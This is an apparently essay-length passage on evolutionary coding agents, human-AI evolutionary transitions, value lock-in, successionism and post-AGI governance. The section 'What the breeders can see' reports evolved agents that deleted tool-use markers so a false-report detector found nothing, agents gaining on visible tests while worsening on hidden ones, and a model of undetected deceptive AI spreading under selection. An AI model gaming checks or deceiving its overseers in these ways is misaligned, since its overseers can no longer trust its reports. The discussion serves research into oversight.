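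In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. They call the usual pattern "jackpot-then-flat", because a few changes produced most of the gains and most attempts produced none. The winning program was typically only four to six generations away from the starting one. About 30 percent of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The systems most often adjusted numbers in an existing program, although changes to a program's basic design were more likely to help.

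Part of the problem may be the source of variation. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models modify small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87 percent of these chains, more than 93 percent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. An older method that makes random changes did not get stuck in this way. Language models make sensible changes, but they seem to return to the same few ideas. Selection might break this repetition, but the experiment did not test that.

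Engineers are working on remedies. *ExpEvolve* (2026) describes a system that detects when its search has stalled. A language model then lists what the eight best programs have in common, and the system looks for alternatives that lack those features. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, chooses parents by how well all their descendants do. But variety is not enough by itself, since *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) reports that runs with more novelty did not end with better results, while runs with frequent small improvements did.

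A fixed test also sets a limit, because no agent can solve more than 100 percent of the problems. Evolution under such a test is at best what Hughes and colleagues call finite open-endedness. People can extend it by setting harder tests, and Zhang and Zhao's team suggests letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. Tests are harder to design for values. A programmer can automatically measure a program's speed, but people disagree about what would make a morality better, and a breeder who scored moralities by present standards would discard any that departed too far from them.

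### Humans and AI as a single unit

So far humans have bred machines much as they breed livestock. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, considers whether humans and machines could instead become parts of one evolving individual. Other organisms have combined in this way during the major evolutionary transitions, as when single cells joined to form bodies. A new individual exists once the combination itself varies, reproduces and passes on its traits.

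AI that merely influences how people live would not meet this standard, even if it affected who had children. Rainey describes two ways AI might meet it. Self-copying AI lineages could form lasting partnerships with humans, much as different species do with each other. Or AI could become part of what parents pass on. If every child received an AI system that had developed from the ones its parents used, each pair of a human and an AI system would descend from earlier pairs, and selection could act on the pairs. This would not require altering anyone's genes or brain.

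Inheritance within families would probably be weak, though, because companies update everyone's software at once. If shared updates replaced a tenth of a system's content every year, only about 7 percent of what was distinctive about the parents' system would remain after 25 years. Families' machines would then differ too little for selection to have much effect.

Rainey's example of businesses avoids this difficulty. Firms compete, but they rarely have offspring that closely resemble them. If an AI held the firm's routines, knowledge and training methods, the firm could copy it into a new office, which would recruit its own staff and work in much the same way. Competition would favour the combinations of people and software that produced the most new offices of this kind. Rainey expects these firms would tend to select and keep people who complied with the AI's decisions.

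In past transitions, the parts lost much of their independence. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in a similar position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. He calls the analysis speculative and gives no probability. Governments could forbid AI-run firms to copy themselves, but he thinks people might not recognise such a transition in time because the AI would still look like a tool.

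### What the breeders can see

Zhang and Hu's team ran into a small version of this problem. Their language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it hadn't, so they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to evolve agents that wouldn't do this. To detect false reports, they had the software mark every real use of a tool and then looked for those marks in the model's own text. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications because it had removed the marks, which left the detector with nothing to find even though the false reports continued.

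The researchers caught this because they could read the code. They also found that such cheating was more common when the agents could see how the detector worked. Pelleriti's team found a milder form in programming contests. On at least 30 percent of the problems checked, two of the four systems improved their scores on the visible tests while doing worse on hidden ones.

Boudry and Friederich consider whether an intelligent machine might hide its selfishness from its breeders. They reply that a machine would already need to be selfish to want to do this, so the argument is circular. But selection can start with only a few such machines, and these could arise by accident. Suppose 1 system in 91 deceives its users, and this makes it 10 percent more successful per generation than the honest ones. If no test can detect the deception, deceptive systems become the majority after about 48 generations.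 If developers catch and remove a tenth of them in every generation, their advantage disappears (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99) and their share slowly falls.

Breeders can therefore control the direction of evolution without catching every case of an unwanted trait, as long as they remove the trait faster than success spreads it. If deception made a system 50 percent more successful, they would have to catch more than a third of the deceivers in each round of selection. They would also have to keep improving their tests, since the deceivers that survive a test tend to be the ones it can't detect. Zhang and Zhao's team warns that self-improving systems could come to change faster than people can check them.

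Unmodified humans could therefore govern for a very long time while intelligence evolved quickly under their rule. The result would depend on which traits they tried to reward and whether their tests measured those traits. A government that wanted honest machines but could only test whether they seemed honest might instead select for machines that were good at deceiving it.

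## What locking in present values would cost or save

If the governments of 1700 had been able to fix their values for a million years, slavery would have stayed legal across much of the world, and many of the people in charge would have considered this a success. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, that we too are living through a moral catastrophe. If he is right, locking in present values could make it permanent.

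### The record of moral error

Since the rise of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rank fixed by birth. MacAskill and Moorhouse blame prevailing moral beliefs for this, not poverty, and note that even the victims often failed to see that anything was wrong. Their main example from the present is the misery of tens of billions of farm animals every year, which they think may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare.

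Readers who care little about animals can substitute another example. Conservatives can point to falling marriage rates, opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. These people disagree about what the catastrophe is, but hardly any of them would want to freeze the world as it is.

We judge the past by our own values, so it naturally looks wrong to us. This weakens the claim that values have improved, but it doesn't support lock-in. If our values are no more likely to be right than those of 1700, there is even less reason to impose them on everyone who comes later.

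### How small the target may be

Moral errors matter more if a single one can spoil an otherwise good future. To measure the loss, MacAskill and Moorhouse give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5. Their essay "No Easy Eutopia" argues that very few of the futures we might reach are mostly great, and that we are unlikely to reach one without aiming at it.

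They test this on a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live in happiness and freedom, bargaining has replaced war, and neither animals nor digital minds suffer much. This future sounds hard to improve, but it might lack most of the value that is possible. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation that stays in one solar system misses nearly all the possible value, because it could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If only pleasure matters, a life of work and friendship wastes resources that could support far more pleasure. But if knowledge and friendship matter for their own sake, a future of blissful machines is almost worthless, even though people in any of these futures might be perfectly content.

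A toy model shows how a few errors could destroy most of the future's value. Suppose that value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The best one in a thousand futures is worth at least about 0.48, and only about 1.5 percent of futures reach half that value, 0.24.

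This assumes the factors are independent, which is doubtful, because a society wise enough to get one right would probably do better on the others too. If all five always had the same value, more futures would come close to the best, but the average future would still be worth only about 0.17, and only 13 percent of futures would be worth at least half as much as the best.

On this scale, if a guaranteed common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.6, we should prefer a 60 percent chance of the best future with a 40 percent chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this isn't intuitive, and add that hoping for such a gamble doesn't mean it would be right to take it. Many people would instead say that the common-sense utopia has most of the value of the best future, because further improvements add less and less value once things are good enough.

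MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that it is hard to state such a view without creating new problems. If good things and bad things each count for less as they accumulate, and we total them separately, then one star system's worth of bad things could keep a civilisation spread across all 10²² reachable stars from being mostly great. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this problem, but then one extra solar system's worth of happiness could take a vast civilisation from being no better than extinction to being nearly as good as possible.

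These difficulties are real, but they concern formulas for value, and someone can reasonably be more confident that the common-sense utopia would be excellent than that any such formula is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mostly set aside moral views on which the value of futures can't be expressed in numbers at all, so their conclusion covers fewer views than it seems to.

### What selection and drift might leave behind

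If good futures are rare, letting values evolve freely is risky too. Selection favours values that spread, whether or not they are good. Slavery spread with farming, and in Bostrom's first scenario competition produces a rich society with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth. Drift doesn't favour good values either. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that society might keep its early 21st-century values and miss the benefits of long reflection, but also that values might lose all connection with human ones and become worthless.

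Present values include much that most of us would want to keep, such as concern for happiness, friendship and fairness. Values that replaced them by accident might include none of these. Present values also include habits that helped people correct mistakes, such as letting critics speak, and those habits might not survive a long period of harsh competition.

Preventing terrible futures is a better reason to fix a few values permanently than to fix all of them. A permanent ban on torture would rule out some of the worst futures and probably none of the best. But it is easy to misjudge which rules are safe. A permanent rule that only biological humans may vote might look like a sensible precaution today. If digital minds turned out to matter as much as people do, the rule could exclude most of the population forever.

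### A break-even comparison

The numbers in this comparison are only an illustration. Let v be the share of the best possible value that present values would achieve if someone locked them in, and let d be the share that values would achieve if they drifted. If people leave values open instead, reflection leads to the full value of 1 with probability q, and otherwise values drift. Locking in is better when

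v > q + (1 − q)d

Suppose d is 0.01. If v is 0.1, locking in is better only if reflection has less than about a 9 percent chance of success. If v is 0.5, the break-even chance rises to about 49 percent. So the closer someone thinks present values would bring us to the best future, the more confident in reflection they need to be before leaving values open.

People could disagree enormously about v. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three moral views. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one view, which sets no upper limit on value, and 0.8 on the other two. Someone who found all three equally likely could take the average, about 0.53, but this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. If it matters ten times as much on the unlimited view, the average falls to about 0.13. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the more plausible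 ways of comparing the views give the unlimited one more weight. The common-sense utopia is also much better than the present world, so v could be even lower for the values people actually hold.

The comparison's most serious fault may be that it leaves out the option of waiting. Lock-in is irreversible, but people who keep values open can still lock them in later. If v is 0.5 and failed reflection still leaves a 90 percent chance of returning to present values and locking them in, the break-even chance of successful reflection falls from 49 percent to about 9 percent. This is a strong reason to delay, as long as people whose values had drifted would still want to go back.

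Some futures are also worse than extinction. If drift tended to produce so much suffering that d was −0.5, the break-even chances would rise to 40 percent for v = 0.1 and 67 percent for v = 0.5. But a locked-in regime could be just as bad and harder to escape.

The formula also leaves out any right later generations have to decide for themselves. It treats "present values" as a single set, although people now alive disagree about abortion, God and the treatment of animals. A real lock-in would probably fix the values of whoever controlled the machines that enforced it.

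### Whether fear of AI is prejudice

Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is partiality towards our own kind. He accuses worried people of "othering" the machines, and says that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong for this attitude. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the charge in an essay on otherness and control. On his reading, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are false, so he attributes the extra fear to arbitrary favouritism.

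He expects AIs to resemble us, because developers will design them to fit into human jobs and laws will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more support. An AI could do a human job well without having human values, and laws might stop protecting people once AIs held most of the real power. Carlsmith also points out that some differences justify fear. For example, parents aren't prejudiced when they keep their babies away from a man who likes to murder. The people most worried about AI generally don't object to its being made of silicon, and are happy to care about its welfare.

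A commenter on the essay thought Carlsmith had overlooked another of Hanson's points, that AIs probably wouldn't act as a bloc, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else. Another reader replied that if none of the AIs were reliably on our side, the result might be much the same.

Hanson's second premise, which is harder to dismiss, is that human values will change so much, even without AI, that our descendants could seem as alien to us as any machine. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by us, but he grants the premise for the sake of argument. He concludes, contrary to Hanson, that if our descendants' values would make the future worthless in our eyes even after full reflection, we have a reason to influence those values as well as the machines'.

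Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the Greeks didn't make us more like them. Our approval proves little, as it did with the primates who might have prevented humans, because successors usually approve of themselves. Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the Greeks, after thinking it through, would be glad that they hadn't controlled us. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he doubts that reason did much to change values.

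This gives people a reason to leave values open without approving of every change. They can welcome the changes they would accept if they fully understood them. But nobody can fully understand them in advance, so the test is hard to apply to the future. Carlsmith also remains uneasy about trying to control the values of people who don't exist yet. He argues that influencing who comes into existence is different from brainwashing someone who already exists. Training an AI is a harder case, because developers repeatedly alter a system that already exists.

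### Whether successors should replace us

Successionism holds that AIs should make the decisions that shape the future, and that a world with no humans left could be at least as good as one with them. These two claims need separate arguments.

The second claim starts from a reasonable premise. If a machine can be happy, its happiness presumably counts as much as ours. People have repeatedly extended moral concern to groups they once ignored, and they may do the same for machines. If machines could live better lives than ours in far greater numbers, as Faggella hopes, reserving the future for humans might waste an immense amount of value.

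But including machines doesn't require removing people. The campaigns against slavery and for women's rights did not propose to replace anyone. Successionists also need a standard for judging whether a successor is better, and simple standards give bad results when taken to extremes. If the standard were complexity, for example, the best possible world would be random noise on one common mathematical definition.

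People may also be entitled to go on existing without proving that nothing better could replace them. Parents don't have to show that their child is better than every possible alternative before they protect it. This is a good argument against replacing people who object, but a much weaker one for giving their descendants every galaxy.

Someone who mainly wants evolution to continue has another reason to be cautious about replacing humans with AI. Human culture has kept producing new things for a very long time, and no AI system has yet done so by itself. A successor might lack some trait that long-term progress needs, and we might not notice before it replaced us. If it then stagnated, nobody would be left to correct the fault.

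Critics also argue that successionism spreads because it resolves a conflict for many people who build AI. These people know the arguments that AI could end in disaster, but they also want to think well of themselves, and they can if they believe that replacing humanity is noble, or at least inevitable. This may well be partly true, but it doesn't show that successionism is false, since one could equally explain the fear of AI by the thrill of knowing a terrible secret.

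Leaders of AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 over who should decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug.

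That distinction is sound but may be hard to maintain. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People could then keep the formal right to decide while depending on machines to identify their options.

### Whether reflection would find better values

MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so committing to one now would be a great mistake. He does not want to lock in present values or leave the future to competition. He hopes society will reach a state he calls "viatopia", from which it can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they are. Viatopia would probably have little risk of catastrophe, many moral views, many futures still open and careful ways of making major decisions.

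The value of this plan depends on how likely reflection is to work. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people with power would come to hold the right values and act on them. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty, they will have to decide what to use it for, and their values may then diverge widely, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way each walks, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

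Past progress is also a limited guide, because many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and organising. The roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter each day can't do this, and engineers could design digital servants that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people could choose advisers who shared their assumptions, as politicians do now. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6 percent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 percent return.

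The nature of morality makes agreement harder still. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, reflection might lead everyone to them, but they might be so strange that people refused to act on them. If there are no such facts, people reflect from their own starting points, and there is little reason to expect them all to reach the same detailed answers.

MacAskill now thinks the future, if we survive, will on average achieve 5 to 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future, up from below 1 percent in his 2022 book. In the break-even example, with d at 0.01, an open future worth 5 to 10 percent of the best implies a q of about 4 to 9 percent. Locking in values would then be better than leaving them open if the resulting future were worth more than a tenth of the best.

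This use of his estimate isn't quite fair, because the estimate also covers futures that end in a bad lock-in. But it reveals a weakness in arguing for openness on the grounds that the target is narrow, since a narrow target is harder to hit through reflection as well as with present values. The better arguments for openness are that people can wait before deciding and may be able to improve the chance that reflection succeeds.

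### Trade between moral views

People may not need to agree on values if they can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as many happy minds as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share the same resources. Those who value bliss and those who value wisdom might build a society that had plenty of both.

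Trade helps least when each group wants as much as possible of something different. For example, two groups that each want every galaxy used to worship their own god have little to offer each other. For trade to help, somebody with the right values must also have enough power to bargain, which is unlikely if only a few people rule. Under majority rule, the majority could ban something it cared little about, even if a minority valued it above everything else.

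Bargaining also invites extortion. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who cared about animals gave in to the demand. Suppose people used 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats of this kind. If bad things count as much as equally large good things, the future loses about 2 percent of its value. If they count a hundred times as much, the future is worse than extinction. Forethought's essay therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, though whoever prevented them would need a lot of power.

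### The danger of a guardian

MacAskill's proposals include preventing autocracy after AGI arrives, agreeing on how to govern space, slowing AI's rapid self-improvement, and making some commitments explicitly temporary. In his 2022 book he suggested a "long reflection", in which people might spend centuries debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. To keep any one culture from taking over during that time, he considered rules against a single country becoming too populous, much as antitrust law prevents one firm from dominating a market. He acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", in which people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

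Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power strong enough to hold back competition between nations could also fix values for good, which is the outcome MacAskill fears. Hanson accepts that competition may eventually make values converge, but he guesses that a central regulator would make them converge much sooner. He also suspects that many people who favour such regulation want present values to win. MacAskill is less sure than they are that present values are best, and Hanson thinks more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt.

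The break-even example shows how large this danger would have to be to outweigh a guardian's benefits. Suppose q is 20 percent and d is 0.01, so an open future is worth about 0.21. A guardian that prevented the worst kinds of competition might raise d to 0.1 and the future's value to 0.28. If the guardian might also seize control and make the future worthless, it would be worth having only if the chance of that were below about 26 percent. A guardian that never seized control could still discourage unpopular ideas, and it would do more harm than good if it reduced q, the chance of successful reflection, from 20 percent to below 12 percent.

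Nobody knows the real chances, but they depend on the kind of guardian. Several countries that agreed to ban specific dangers and could inspect each other would be less likely to seize control than a world government with a general power to regulate competition. They might also be less effective, since great powers find such agreements hard to reach and keep.

Temporary commitments would reduce the danger further. A treaty that lapsed after thirty years unless its members renewed it would give each generation a chance to reject it. This would work only if the treaty's enforcers couldn't stop members from letting it lapse.
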